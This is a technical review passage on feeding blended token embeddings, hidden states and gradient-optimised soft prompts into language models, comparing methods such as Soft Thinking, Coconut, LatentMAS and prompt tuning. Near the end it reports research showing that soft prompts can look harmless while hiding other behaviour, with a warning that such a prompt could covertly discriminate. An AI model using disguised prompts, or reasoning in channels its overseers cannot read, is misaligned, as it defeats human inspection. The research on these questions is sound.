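In all eight models, the trained network preserves blends less well than its untrained copies do. The gap is 0.19 in the smallest Qwen model and 0.48 in the two largest. The architecture causes some of the distortion, and training adds a lot more.

The trained networks' poorer preservation of blends is more likely due to what they learned than to a lack of blends in their training data. The untrained copies never received a blend either, and they preserve blends better. A network that confidently answers "hot" for lava and "cold" for a fridge has to switch answers somewhere between the two embeddings, and the switch tends to be steeper the more confident the network is at both ends. An untrained network doesn't distinguish them this way, so it has no such switch. This would also explain why larger models do worse, if they separate the two answers more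 sharply. The explanation is a conjecture, because Backour's controls can't show which aspect of training is responsible, as the paper acknowledges. A direct test would train two otherwise identical models, one with blends in its data and one without.

At least some of these models were probably trained partly on images. Backour cites the Qwen team's announcement of Qwen3.5, whose title describes it as a step towards "native multimodal agents", and multimodal models usually take images as well as text. If Qwen3.5 was trained on images, that did not prevent the collapse. It may have reduced the collapse, but the experiment can't show this without a text-only version of the same model for comparison.

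### Whether the two findings conflict

Marro and colleagues describe smooth transitions and Backour describes collapse, but their measurements are compatible. If α stays at 0, climbs in a straight line of slope s through the midpoint, and then stays at 1, the average error is (1 − 1/s)/4, so CALIB is 1/s. Qwen3.5-4B's score of 0.332 therefore corresponds to a slope of about 3, and Qwen3.5-27B's score of 0.130 to a slope of 7.7. Marro and colleagues measured an average slope of 6.2, which lies between the two.

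The comparison is rough because one study measured answer probabilities at their steepest point, in older models, while the other measured hidden states over the whole range. But a curve can be both continuous and steep. With a slope of 7.7, the whole transition takes 13% of the path, so an experimenter who takes 40 steps will see about five intermediate answers and call the change smooth. At nearly 90% of the weights, the model still gives the answer it would give for one token alone.

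That leaves the green fruit. A model's scores for the next token depend linearly on its final vector, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. If that vector is a weighted average of the vectors for tokens A and B, the scores are averages too, and exponentiating turns them into products:

q(y) ∝ q_A(y)^w × q_B(y)^(1−w)

Here q_A and q_B are the model's next-token probabilities after A alone and after B alone, and q gives those after the blend. Backour derives this formula for another purpose, but it offers a simple explanation of "green". Suppose, with invented numbers, that "apples" gives red 70%, green 25% and yellow 5%, and that "bananas" gives yellow 70%, green 25% and red 5%. For an even blend, the product is 0.19 for red, 0.19 for yellow and 0.25 for green. After rescaling, green has 40% and the others 30% each. Green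 becomes the most likely answer because it is plausible for both fruits, and its probability rises well above the 25% it had with either fruit alone. Marro and colleagues found this kind of overshoot in 21% of cases. Neither the answer "green" nor the overshoot requires the model to have a concept of a fruit between apples and bananas.

Backour's score couldn't rule out their interpretation. The recovered weight discards everything at right angles to the line between the two tokens. A blend that acquired its own meaning would probably move in one of those directions, and CALIB would not detect it.

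### Blends fed back at every step

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers. At each step, it normally computes probabilities for the next token and picks one. *Soft Thinking* introduced a method in which the model instead blends the embeddings of the most probable tokens (10 or 15 worked best). Each embedding is weighted by its token's probability, rescaled so that the weights sum to 1. The blend becomes the next input. When the most probable token is the marker that ends the reasoning, the model switches to ordinary tokens and writes its answer.

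The argument for the method starts from how a reasoner would ideally treat an uncertain step. The probability of a final answer y is a sum over every token t that the model might have chosen:

P(y) = Σ p(t) × P(y | t)

The number of branches multiplies at each step, so following all of them is impossible. The method replaces the sum over branches with a single run on the average input, P(y | Σ p(t) e(t)). The two results are equal if the model's output depends linearly on that input. *Soft Thinking* presents this as a linear approximation, but Backour's measurements suggest that the approximation is poor when the tokens lead to different answers.

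The reported results were still good. The table shows the average accuracy (in percent) on four sets of mathematics and science questions, and the change in reasoning length for correct answers.

| Model | Ordinary reasoning | Blends | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 83.84 | 86.32 | −11.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81.32 | 83.03 | −22.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 81.31 | 82.42 | −17.9% |

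Gains on programming problems were below one percentage point. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics competition, where QwQ-32B's score rose from 76.9% to 83.3%, or about two more problems solved.

These scores depend on an extra rule called Cold Stop. At every step, it computes the entropy of the probabilities, H = −Σ p log p, which is 0 when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads. A counter goes up by one each time H is below a threshold and otherwise resets to zero. Once the counter reaches a set length, between 128 and 1,024 steps, the rule inserts the end-of-reasoning marker and forces the model to answer. The published scores use whichever threshold and length performed best, which favours the method.

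Without the Cold Stop rule for ending reasoning, QwQ-32B scored 73.3% on AIME 2024 and 57.0% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Ordinary reasoning scored higher on both, at 76.9% and 62.0%. The entire gain on these two tests depends on the stopping rule, and the comparison doesn't include ordinary reasoning with the same rule.

*Soft Thinking* reports that without the rule, the model begins to repeat itself and continues until it reaches the length limit. The paper calls this "generation collapse" and attributes it to unfamiliar inputs. This is the most direct support for the off-manifold claim in the work on blends. But models that always choose the most probable ordinary token also tend to repeat themselves, so the repetition alone can't show that unfamiliar vectors caused it.

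Giving the five most probable tokens equal weights caused a worse failure. QwQ-32B then solved 6.7% of the AIME problems and 7.5% of the programming problems, and its outputs averaged over 30,000 tokens against a limit of 32,768. The average of five orthogonal embeddings of equal length lies 63 degrees from each of them, so these inputs are much further from any token embedding than a typical probability-weighted blend. That distance could explain the failure, but equal weights also destroy information. When the model assigns 99% probability to 4 as the next digit, an equal average gives that digit a fifth of the weight and divides the rest among four unlikely tokens. This would make arithmetic difficult even for a network that handled blends perfectly.

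### The heaviest token takes over

A team at Baidu tested the same method on three models and eight benchmarks in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*. The table gives average accuracy in percent. "Greedy" means the model always takes the most probable token, and the last column shows results for the team's own remedy.

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Greedy | Plain blends | Blends with Gumbel noise |
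|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.50 | 71.57 | 72.13 | 79.55 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.35 | 82.64 | 80.06 | 83.04 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 82.99 | 76.85 | 79.21 | 83.41 |

Plain blends did worse than ordinary sampling in all three models. Cold Stop probably explains much of the disagreement with the original results. The team doesn't mention this rule in its description of plain blending, and its QwQ-32B scores, 76.7% on AIME 2024 and 57.7% on LiveCodeBench, are close to those that *Soft Thinking* gives for the method without it.

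To find the reason, the team collected nearly a million reasoning steps from QwQ-32B. At the steps they compared, they ran the model separately with the whole blend, with only its most probable token, and with only its second most probable token. The predictions after the blend were nearly identical to those after the top token, and often about as different as possible from those after the second.

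The team picked steps where the two leading tokens led to very different predictions, and set the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 by hand to exclude blends that were lopsided to begin with. They then used the logit lens, which converts the hidden state at each layer into the tokens the network would predict if it stopped there. During the first two or three layers, the blend's predictions increasingly overlapped with those of both tokens. In later layers, the overlap with the heavier token rose until it was complete while the overlap with the lighter one fell, so a lead of 0.6 to 0.4 was enough to decide the outcome. Backour's scores follow a similar pattern, with a mild loss after the first layer and a severe one later.

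A chain of blends resembles greedy decoding, as expected if the heaviest token determines each prediction. When the team recorded the heaviest token at every step, the resulting text was much closer to the greedy text than ordinary samples were. They call this the "Greedy Pitfall".

Their remedy adds randomness to the weights. It draws a random number g for each token from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail, and computes

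new weight of token i = exp((log pᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

The constant τ controls how far the weight spreads over several tokens. With this kind of noise, token i has exactly probability pᵢ of ending up heaviest, so the heaviest token is drawn as in ordinary sampling, with some of the other tokens mixed in. In a model where the heaviest token dominates, this is close to ordinary sampling, which would explain why accuracy recovers. The rest of the blend accounts for the difference from ordinary sampling, which is only 0.4 to 1.1 points. Dirichlet noise, another way to randomise the weights, beat ordinary sampling in only one of the three models.

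### A loss that a perfect network would share

Backour shows that repeated feedback would destroy blends even if every layer preserved them exactly. The softmax is the cause, which can be shown with only two tokens.

Call the tokens A and B, let w be the weight on A, and suppose that the next token must again be A or B. Let Δ_A be the log-odds of A over B after the model receives A alone, which is log(q_A(A) / q_A(B)), and let Δ_B be the same quantity after it receives B alone. If the network carries the blend perfectly to the output scores, the log-odds after the blend are the weighted average

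wΔ_A + (1 − w)Δ_B

The algebra is simpler with u = 2w − 1, which is −1 for pure B, 0 for an even blend and 1 for pure A. Substituting w = (1 + u)/2 turns the weighted average into b + L·u, with

b = (Δ_A + Δ_B)/2 and L = (Δ_A − Δ_B)/2

Here b is a lean towards A that is the same for both inputs, and L measures how strongly the two inputs disagree about what comes next. For two tokens, the softmax turns log-odds x into a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−x)). That probability becomes the new weight on A, so the new u is 2/(1 + e^(−x)) − 1, which equals tanh(x/2). This gives the recursion

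u(t+1) = tanh((b + L·u(t))/2)

The same equation appears in the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet, in which the atoms align once their coupling is strong enough. When x is small, tanh(x) is nearly x, so with b = 0 each step multiplies a small imbalance by about L/2. The imbalance grows if L is above 2 and shrinks if L is below 2. The table starts from u = 0.1, a blend with 55% of its weight on A.

| Step | u with L = 4 | Weight on A | u with L = 1 | Weight on A |
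|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 55% | 0.100 | 55.0% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 60% | 0.050 | 52.5% |
| 2 | 0.38 | 69% | 0.025 | 51.2% |
| 3 | 0.64 | 82% | 0.012 | 50.6% |
| 4 | 0.85 | 93% | 0.006 | 50.3% |
| 5 | 0.94 | 97% | 0.003 | 50.2% |

No value of L preserves every blend. With L = 4, a slight majority becomes nearly total within five steps, and u then settles at about 0.96. With L = 1, the blend stays mixed but loses its original proportions. A 70/30 blend and a 30/70 blend both drift to 50/50, after which they can't be distinguished later in the chain.

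The threshold is low. When b is 0, L is the log-odds that each token gives to its own successor, so L = 2 corresponds to odds of about 7 to 1. L will often exceed 2 when two lines of reasoning continue differently.

The loss arises because the model averages scores rather than probabilities. If it averaged the two probability distributions, each step would multiply u by tanh(L/2), which is 0.96 when L = 4. The imbalance of 0.1 would still be 0.08 after five steps.

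In real text, L and b change at every step as the tokens and context change. Backour measured both in Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma 4 E4B over 50 steps for each of the 1,000 test items. Backour ran the model on the two pure tokens, took the most probable successor of each as the next pair, and mixed only the output scores, so that no layer could distort the blend. L stayed mostly above 2, and b was much smaller. Blends that began just above and just below an even split soon moved to opposite extremes.

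A further test divided L by a temperature, and the behaviour changed from amplifying to merging at about L = 2, as the theory predicts. The test put measured values of L into the recursion without rerunning the model, so it shows that the prediction holds when the context changes, but it can't show that the recursion describes how a real network responds to blends.

Raising the temperature lowers L but only exchanges one kind of loss for the other. Backour describes two published methods in terms of this tradeoff: SeLaR, which pushes the blend away from its dominant token, and Mixture of Inputs, which changes the weights before feeding them back. Both would have to keep L low without letting it fall so far that different blends merge. The problem is harder for blends of K tokens because the correction depends on the context. Backour proves that the correction can require K − 1 separate quantities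 at each step if changes in context can shift all the proportions independently. The paper doesn't test whether this condition holds.

None of this depends on whether the model was trained on blends. A network trained only on blends would follow the same recursion if it converted its output to probabilities and fed back the weighted average of the token embeddings, unless training also changed L.

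### Training on blends

If models handle blends poorly only because they have never seen them, training on blends should solve the problem. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* tries this with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many chains of thought and training makes those that lead to correct answers more likely. Generating different chains requires randomness, which plain blends lack, so the paper adds random noise to each blend, about a third the size of a typical embedding.

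The experiments compared three kinds of training. "Hard" training uses ordinary tokens, "soft" training uses blends of token embeddings with added noise, and "fuzzy" training uses nearly a single token embedding, with the same noise added. The table gives results for Llama 3.2 3B after training on GSM8K, with ordinary tokens at test time. "Any of 32" is the share of problems the model solves at least once in 32 attempts.

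| Training | GSM8K, one greedy attempt | GSM8K, any of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 96.8 |
| Hard | 75.9 | 94.1 |
| Fuzzy | 76.7 | 97.4 |
| Soft | 77.2 | 97.9 |

Across the models and datasets, the three methods performed about equally when the model had one attempt, and soft and fuzzy training performed better overall when it had 32 attempts. Soft and fuzzy training also did less harm to performance on other datasets. After Llama 3.1 8B was trained on GSM8K, its score on the harder MATH-500 problems fell from 44.4% to 20.2% with hard training, but was 44.7% with soft training and 44.6% with fuzzy training.

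Fuzzy training is the important control because it includes noise but almost no blending. It does nearly as well as soft training, so most of the benefit probably comes from the noise. The blends also use a temperature of 0.5, which doubles every difference between scores. This doubles L in Backour's recursion, so a slight majority grows whenever the original L is above 1.

Even after soft training, the models generally did best with ordinary tokens at test time. The experiments also showed no benefit from blends for models trained in the ordinary way, contrary to what *Soft Thinking* reports. They measured accuracy, entropy and how well the models predicted correct answers, none of which shows whether the trained models preserve the proportions of a blend.

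In *SofT-GRPO*, Zheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) argue that the noise in that method is in the wrong place. A vocabulary has far more tokens than an embedding has entries, so many different sets of weights give the same vector. When a noisy vector leads to a correct answer, the vector therefore doesn't determine which token's probability should be reinforced. They add Gumbel noise to the log-probabilities instead, as the Baidu team did, which also keeps every input inside the convex hull of the embeddings. In tests on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, average accuracy was 0.13 points higher with one attempt and 2.19 points higher with 32 than after the same kind of reinforcement learning on ordinary tokens.

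Both training methods make blends usable, with accuracy close to that of ordinary tokens and more variety across repeated attempts. But a network could achieve these results while still following only the token with the largest weight at each step. According to Backour's summary, *The Illusion of Superposition?* found signs that a continuous input holds several possibilities at once only in models trained from scratch to reason that way, not in fine-tuned pretrained models. Backour suggests another way to avoid the recursion, which is to leave out the softmax and feed the model's hidden state straight back as the next input, as the method Coconut does.

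## Hidden states fed back as inputs

After each reasoning step, Coconut takes the final layer's hidden state at the last position and uses it as the next input in place of a token embedding. This avoids the recursion that erodes blends, but a hidden state differs from a token embedding in more ways than a blend does.

### How a hidden state differs from an embedding

A blend is a weighted average of rows that the first layer already handles, but a final hidden state h is shaped by training to predict the next token. Training pushes h towards a higher dot product with the correct token's output row than with the others, regardless of how the first layer would respond to h. If some vector v has nearly the same dot product with every output row, adding v to h shifts all the scores by nearly the same amount, and the softmax cancels the shared shift. So h can contain a large component that barely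 affects the prediction but would reach every sublayer if h were fed back as an input.

Final hidden states and token embeddings also differ in length. Most recent models apply RMSNorm to the final hidden state before computing the scores. In Qwen3-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 entries, this gives the state a length of √4096 = 64 before the learned multipliers are applied, while the rows of the embedding table have an average length of 1.38. If the first layer adds an update of length 10 at right angles to its input, it turns an embedding of average length by 82 degrees but an input of length 64 by only 9.

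One reason the hidden state h could work as an input is that the state at position t contains the model's prediction for position t + 1, where Coconut inserts it. In a model that uses the same embedding table for input and output, h also has relatively high dot products with the embeddings of the likely next tokens.

Researchers accept these mismatches because a hidden state could hold far more than a token. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, estimate how much more. They assume that a state with D entries combines D independent features, each of which can be absent, positive or negative. That allows 3^D different states, while a text of T tokens from a vocabulary of size V has V^T possible forms. To match one state, the text therefore needs

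T ≥ D × log 3 / log V

tokens, or about 377 for Qwen3-8B. This is a calculation of capacity under a generous assumption. It doesn't show that real hidden states contain that much, or that the first layer could use it.

### Training a model on its own states

Coconut addresses this problem by training the model on these inputs. The model first learns to reason in ordinary text. Training then replaces the written steps with hidden states in stages, starting from the beginning of the chain, so the model doesn't have to learn the whole format at once.

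Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) report in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* that Coconut outperformed written reasoning on certain logic problems that require a lot of search, but written reasoning remained more accurate on GSM8K. When they skipped the stages and trained on the full set of hidden states from the start, the model did no better than one trained to answer without reasoning. Because this model received hidden states throughout its training, its failure may have more to do with the difficulty of learning a chain of steps without written examples than with the unfamiliar vectors.

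CODI, a later method, gives the model more guidance. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a teacher that reasons in text and a student that reasons in continuous vectors. The student is trained to reach the right answer and to match the teacher's hidden states at chosen steps. The paper uses CODI and Coconut versions of GPT-2, a one-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and Qwen3-4B, so neither method is tied to one model family.

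Researchers disagree about whether trained models use the extra capacity. Hao and colleagues argue that a single Coconut state can encode several possible next steps, which would let the model explore them in parallel. The negative result for fine-tuned models in *The Illusion of Superposition?* counts against their claim.

### Two repairs without training

Norm matching corrects the length and nothing else. Liu and colleagues apply it when their vision-language models run on their own hidden states, for up to 1,024 steps, before another network compresses the result into a message. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, their formula is

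new input = α × h / ‖h‖

where α is the average length of the model's token embeddings. In the Qwen3-8B example, this shrinks the vector from 64 to 1.38, and the first layer can again turn it by the usual amount. Liu and colleagues don't report a comparison without norm matching.

LatentMAS, the system that Zou and colleagues built, tries to correct the direction as well. Every token has an output row w_x and an input row e_x, so the two tables together work like a dictionary between the output space and the input space. Zou and colleagues look for one matrix, W_a, that translates all the entries as well as possible. They choose it to minimise

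Σ_x ‖β w_x W_a − e_x‖²

where β is the length of a hidden state divided by the average length of an embedding. This is ordinary least squares, and its solution is

W_a = (1/β) (W_outᵀ W_out)⁻¹ W_outᵀ W_in

Here W_out and W_in are the complete output and input tables. In practice, the method adds a small constant to keep the inverse stable. It computes the matrix once and multiplies every hidden state by it before feeding the state back.

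This might work because, if h is a weighted sum of output rows, β Σ σ_x w_x, the map turns it into approximately Σ σ_x e_x, the same weighted sum of input rows. The result resembles a blend, except that some weights can be negative and they need not sum to 1. Zou and colleagues prove that the remaining gap between mapped states and embeddings is no larger than the total fitting error, provided that both kinds of vector arise from the same weights. That condition is doubtful, because a real embedding is a single row while a hidden state may combine many. The fit also can't be exact, because Qwen3-8B has about 150,000 tokens, which gives roughly 37 numbers to match for every adjustable number in the matrix.

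The two repairs are almost the same in models that use one table for input and output. In these models W_out equals W_in, so the solution simplifies to the identity matrix divided by β. The map then only rescales h to the average length of an embedding, which is norm matching. Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B both share their tables. Zou and colleagues plot hidden states from Qwen3-4B moving back towards the embeddings after the map, but in that model nearly all of the movement must come from the change in length.

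### LatentMAS within one model

LatentMAS uses several agents, which are copies of one model with different instructions. In its sequential version, a planner, a critic and a refiner each run for up to 80 steps with their own hidden states as inputs, and then a solver writes the answer in text.

Agents in LatentMAS pass each other their KV caches rather than hidden states as inputs. A KV cache stores the keys and values that attention computes for each position in every layer, so that later positions can use them without the model recomputing them. Each agent places the previous agent's cache before its own. The cache is already in the right format because all the agents are the same model. The only unfamiliar inputs are therefore the hidden states that each agent feeds back to itself.

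Zou and colleagues compared LatentMAS with a single model and with a team that communicates in text. The table shows percent accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and HumanEval-Plus, a set of Python problems.

| Model | MedQA, single | MedQA, text team | MedQA, LatentMAS | HumanEval-Plus, single | HumanEval-Plus, text team | HumanEval-Plus, LatentMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47.7 | 65.3 | 66.3 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 79.9 |
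| Qwen3-8B | 53.0 | 75.0 | 75.3 | 74.4 | 80.5 | 80.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.7 | 80.3 | 80.7 | 76.8 | 81.1 | 86.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.7 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 39.6 | 43.2 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 59.0 | 65.0 | 65.3 | 51.2 | 55.4 | 56.7 |

LatentMAS mostly matched the teams that communicated in text, with an occasional larger gain, and its sequential version generated about 71% fewer tokens on average. The models were text-only and their weights were unchanged, so these results disprove a strong form of the off-manifold claim, that any input vector other than a token embedding causes gibberish.

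The linear map raised accuracy by 2.3% to 5.3% on the three benchmarks where Zou and colleagues tested it, so the models still worked without it, when they received raw hidden states. Gen-Verse's *LatentMAS*, the public code for the method, lets users turn the map on or off depending on the task and the model.

Good scores don't prove that the hidden states contributed much. The caches also contain the question and each agent's instructions in ordinary tokens, and the solver has its own prompt, so it could answer many questions even if the hidden states contained nothing useful. Zou and colleagues report that Qwen3-14B's accuracy on three tasks generally rose with the number of steps, peaked at 40 to 80, then levelled off or fell. This suggests that the steps help, but the benefit could come from the extra computation that any additional positions would provide, rather than from the content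 of the vectors. Telling these apart would require a run with unrelated vectors.

Another experiment tests whether a model can still write coherently after receiving its own hidden states as inputs. Zou and colleagues had each agent reason in hidden states and then pass on the last 128 tokens of decoded text instead of its cache. With Qwen3-8B, this team scored 85.5% on GSM8K, compared with 81.1% for a single model and 93.8% for the full LatentMAS. If the hidden states had made the agents' text incoherent, the team would probably not have outscored a single model.

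Zou and colleagues also had agents write text alongside their hidden reasoning, to make errors easier to trace. In a sample of 80 GSM8K problems that LatentMAS solved and 20 that it did not, the text was correct for 77 of the solved problems and wrong for 18 of the 20 unsolved ones. They take this as evidence that the text faithfully reflects the hidden reasoning. The pattern could also arise because some problems are easier than others, and a model tends to get an easy problem right whichever way it reasons.

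### Passing states between model families

Zou and colleagues assume that all agents have layers of the same shape, and they suggest a trained adapter for teams that mix models. A programmer with the username nhminle instead published LatentMAS-Hybrid, a modified version of the code that realigns one model's states for use in another. Liu and colleagues compared LatentMAS-Hybrid with their own method, and this test produced the clearest recorded collapse.

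They used two teams of four agents. Gemma-3-4B was the planner and refiner in one team, and LFM2.5-VL-1.6B was in the other. In both teams, Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking was the critic and wrote the final answer. The table shows accuracy on 200 GSM8K problems for different numbers of hidden-state steps.

| Steps | Gemma and Qwen | LFM and Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.5% | 23.5% |
| 48 | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| 128 | 0.0% | 16.5% |
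| 192 | 0.5% | 18.0% |
| 256 | 0.0% | 20.0% |
| 512 | 0.0% | 12.5% |
| 1,024 | 0.5% | 14.0% |

Liu and colleagues also measured how plausible the answers were as text. They computed each answer's perplexity under three other language models. Perplexity is low when a model assigns high probability to each successive token. For the Gemma and Qwen team, mean perplexity rose from 810,000 at the shortest setting to 86 million at the longest. A model that gave equal probability to each of 150,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 150,000 on any text, so the three models rated the answers as less likely than uniform guessing would.

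The LFM and Qwen team behaved differently. With few steps, its perplexity was about 10 to 12, consistent with readable text. With more steps, perplexity jumped to 810,000 and then ranged from one million to tens of millions, yet the team still solved 12% to 20% of the problems. GSM8K answers are numbers rather than multiple-choice letters, so random text would almost never be correct, and some answers must have remained intelligible. The average perplexity could still be this high because a few extremely unlikely answers can dominate it.

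The same Gemma and Qwen team did much better when it exchanged blends using CIPHER, a method in which the sender uses its next-token probabilities to weight each blend. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of communication between models, describes embeddings as the least informative kind of message but the most robust to a change of model. Hidden states, by contrast, require the receiver to have a similar architecture. The next table shows the team's results on 256 GSM8K problems and all 164 HumanEval-Plus problems.

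| What the agents send | GSM8K | HumanEval-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Text, with the normal length limit | 80.5% | 40.9% |
| Text, at most 256 tokens per message | 79.3% | 34.1% |
| Blends (CIPHER), 256 per message | 65.6% | 21.3% |
| Hidden states (LatentMAS-Hybrid), 32 steps | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CIPHER scored about 13 points below text messages of the same length on both tests, a substantial loss but not a total failure. This is consistent with the idea that the first layer handles vectors better when they are close to token embeddings. However, if most of CIPHER's blends had nearly all their weight on one token, its messages were close to ordinary text, and the comparison provides little evidence about genuine mixtures.

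### What might have caused the collapse

The limit on answer length may explain many of the LFM team's failures at low perplexity in the first experiment. Liu and colleagues allowed only 256 tokens per answer, and Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking, a reasoning model that normally writes at length before it answers, may often have reached the limit before answering. A run in which Qwen answered alone under the same limit would show how much of the loss came from the hidden states, but Liu and colleagues don't report one. The limit can't explain the Gemma team's result, because that team also solved none of the 256 problems in the second experiment, where it could write up to 2,048 tokens.

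A fault in the code is a more serious possibility. Gemma models multiply each token embedding by the square root of the vector's width before the first layer. For Gemma-3-4B, whose vectors have 2,560 entries, that factor is about 51. If the code fits a map to the rows of the stored embedding table and inserts the results after this multiplication, every inserted vector will be about 51 times too short. If the code applies the factor twice, every vector will be about 51 times too long. Liu and colleagues don't say whether LatentMAS-Hybrid handles this scaling correctly. A fault that affected only Gemma could explain the much better results with LFM, but LFM's hidden states could also be easier to translate for Qwen.

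Faulty matching of the two vocabularies is less likely to be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues also used LatentMAS-Hybrid's token-matching method for CIPHER, which still worked. Any error is probably in the steps that only hidden states go through, such as the map between models or the transfer of caches.

Liu and colleagues also stood to benefit if the competing method did badly, and they ran software that neither they nor the inventors of LatentMAS had written. They identify the exact version of the code, so others can repeat the test. The most useful check would be to run LatentMAS-Hybrid with Gemma in every role. If accuracy stayed at zero, the cause would be the code or Gemma's response to its own states, not translation between model families.

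The collapse, if genuine, doesn't support the claim that image training makes a model robust to unfamiliar vectors in general. Gemma-3-4B, LFM2.5-VL-1.6B and Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking are all vision-language models, while the Qwen3 and Llama models that worked with LatentMAS are text-only. The two sets of experiments differ in too many ways to show that image training made the results worse. A defender of the claim could reply that image training prepares a model for continuous vectors only in its image slots, and LatentMAS inserts hidden states where text tokens would go.

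## Vectors optimised for a text-only model

In most of the experiments so far, researchers took existing vectors, such as an average of embeddings or a hidden state, and observed how the model responded. They can also choose a response first and search for an input vector that produces it. Text-only models respond so reliably to vectors found this way that these results are the strongest evidence against the claim that models fail on any vector that is not a token embedding.

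### Learning a prompt by gradient descent

The search uses the gradient, which gives the effect on the loss of a small change to each number in the input vector. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, used it to adapt models to new tasks without changing their weights. Their method has four steps:

1. Place a few trainable vectors, called a soft prompt, in front of the embeddings of the input text. They can start as random numbers, as embeddings of common tokens, or as embeddings of the possible answers.
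2. Run the frozen model on the whole sequence and compute the loss, −log p(correct answer | soft prompt, input text).
3. Compute the gradient of the loss for the soft prompt only, and change its vectors slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. Repeat with other examples of the task, for 30,000 steps in the main experiments.

The finished soft prompt stays the same for every input in a task. In the largest model tested, a version of T5 with 11 billion parameters, a prompt of five vectors contains only 20,480 numbers.

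Lester and colleagues tested prompt tuning on SuperGLUE, a set of eight English comprehension tasks. It did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in small models but matched it at 11 billion parameters. At that size, a single vector was enough for strong results, and the vectors' starting values made no difference.

Prompt tuning did fail in some T5 models, probably for a reason unrelated to the vectors. T5 originally learned to fill gaps in text, and every output in its training began with a special marker. When Lester and colleagues tuned prompts for these original models, only two of the five sizes worked well. On many tasks, the middle sizes scored 0% because they never gave a valid answer. They usually copied part of the input or returned nothing. Lester and colleagues then trained each model for up to 100,000 more steps to continue ordinary text, after which prompt tuning worked reliably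 at every size. That extra training contained no continuous inputs, so it can't have helped by making the models familiar with them. The improvement supports their prediction that a prompt alone would not easily override the original models' tendency to produce markers.

A learned vector can also have any length. *Scaled Prompt-Tuning for Few-Shot Natural Language Generation* (2023) describes a "representation gap" between soft prompts and token embeddings, and adds a trained multiplier for each vector to narrow the gap. Ordinary prompt tuning can already change a vector's length, so the multiplier adds no new possible inputs and can only make good ones easier to find.

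### Prompts that spell something else

To interpret their soft prompts, Lester and colleagues looked up the token embeddings closest to each vector. They found groups of related words, such as "Technology", "technology" and "technological", which they did not find around random vectors. They took this as a sign that the learned vectors are "word-like".

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that the nearest tokens can be almost anything. They picked an unrelated piece of text for each prompt and trained the prompt to solve a task while staying close to the embeddings of that text. Their loss is

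task loss + γ × (average squared distance between the prompt vectors and the embeddings of the chosen text)

where γ sets the strength of the pull towards the text. They used GPT-2 Large, five classification tasks and 62 texts, some of them instructions for other tasks and some random sentences. The table compares these prompts with unrestricted prompts of the same length. The last column measures how well the nearest tokens match the chosen text.

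| Task | Accuracy, unrestricted | Accuracy, near unrelated text | Match with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes (SST-2) | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five classes (SST-5) | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics (AGNews) | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective (Subj) | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer sought (TREC) | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

In one case, the tokens nearest to the prompt formed a C++ function that keeps a number within a given range, and the prompt classified film reviews into five classes with 50.5% accuracy. Prompts near a correct description of the task lost about 1.5% of their accuracy compared with unrestricted prompts, about the same as prompts near irrelevant text.

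Matching a vector to its nearest token measures closeness only loosely, because Khashabi and colleagues define the nearest token as the one with the highest dot product. Multiplying a vector by ten therefore does not change its nearest token. But the loss also penalises Euclidean distance, which keeps the vectors from drifting far from the token embeddings.

Blends of two tokens often had nearly the same effect as the more heavily weighted token alone, but these prompts don't have the effect of their nearest tokens. This is probably because a blend moves from one token's embedding towards another's, while gradient descent can move a vector in whichever direction changes the output most. GPT-2 Large has 1,280 entries per vector, so the search can adjust about 18,000 numbers in a prompt of 14 vectors. With only four vectors, Khashabi and colleagues found it hard to satisfy both goals, and the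 match fell below 60%.

They explain the result by noting that every token is the nearest neighbour of infinitely many vectors, and that a deep network can respond very differently to vectors that share a nearest token. The results for larger models fit this explanation, since on SST-2 the restriction lowered accuracy by 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 and by 0.2% in the largest. They also warn that a company could sell a soft prompt for ranking job applicants that discriminates against a minority, even though its nearest tokens read as a harmless description.

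### A whole text in one vector

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much information a frozen model can extract from one optimised vector. For each text, they start with a random vector m, place it before the text, and adjust it to minimise

−[log p(t₁ | m) + log p(t₂ | m, t₁) + log p(t₃ | m, t₁, t₂) + …]

where t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of the text. The search takes up to 5,000 steps, which can mean 10 to 20 minutes on one A100 processor. If it succeeds, the model can write out the text from m alone.

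The table shows the longest texts for which the models predicted at least 99% of the tokens correctly when given the correct preceding tokens at each step. Without those tokens, one early mistake could cause errors in the rest of the text. The random texts are strings of words drawn from a list of 100,000.

| Model | Novels, tokens | Random words, tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 80 | 65 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 160 | 139 |
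| Mamba 1.4B (not a transformer) | 512 | 288 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 512 | 316 |
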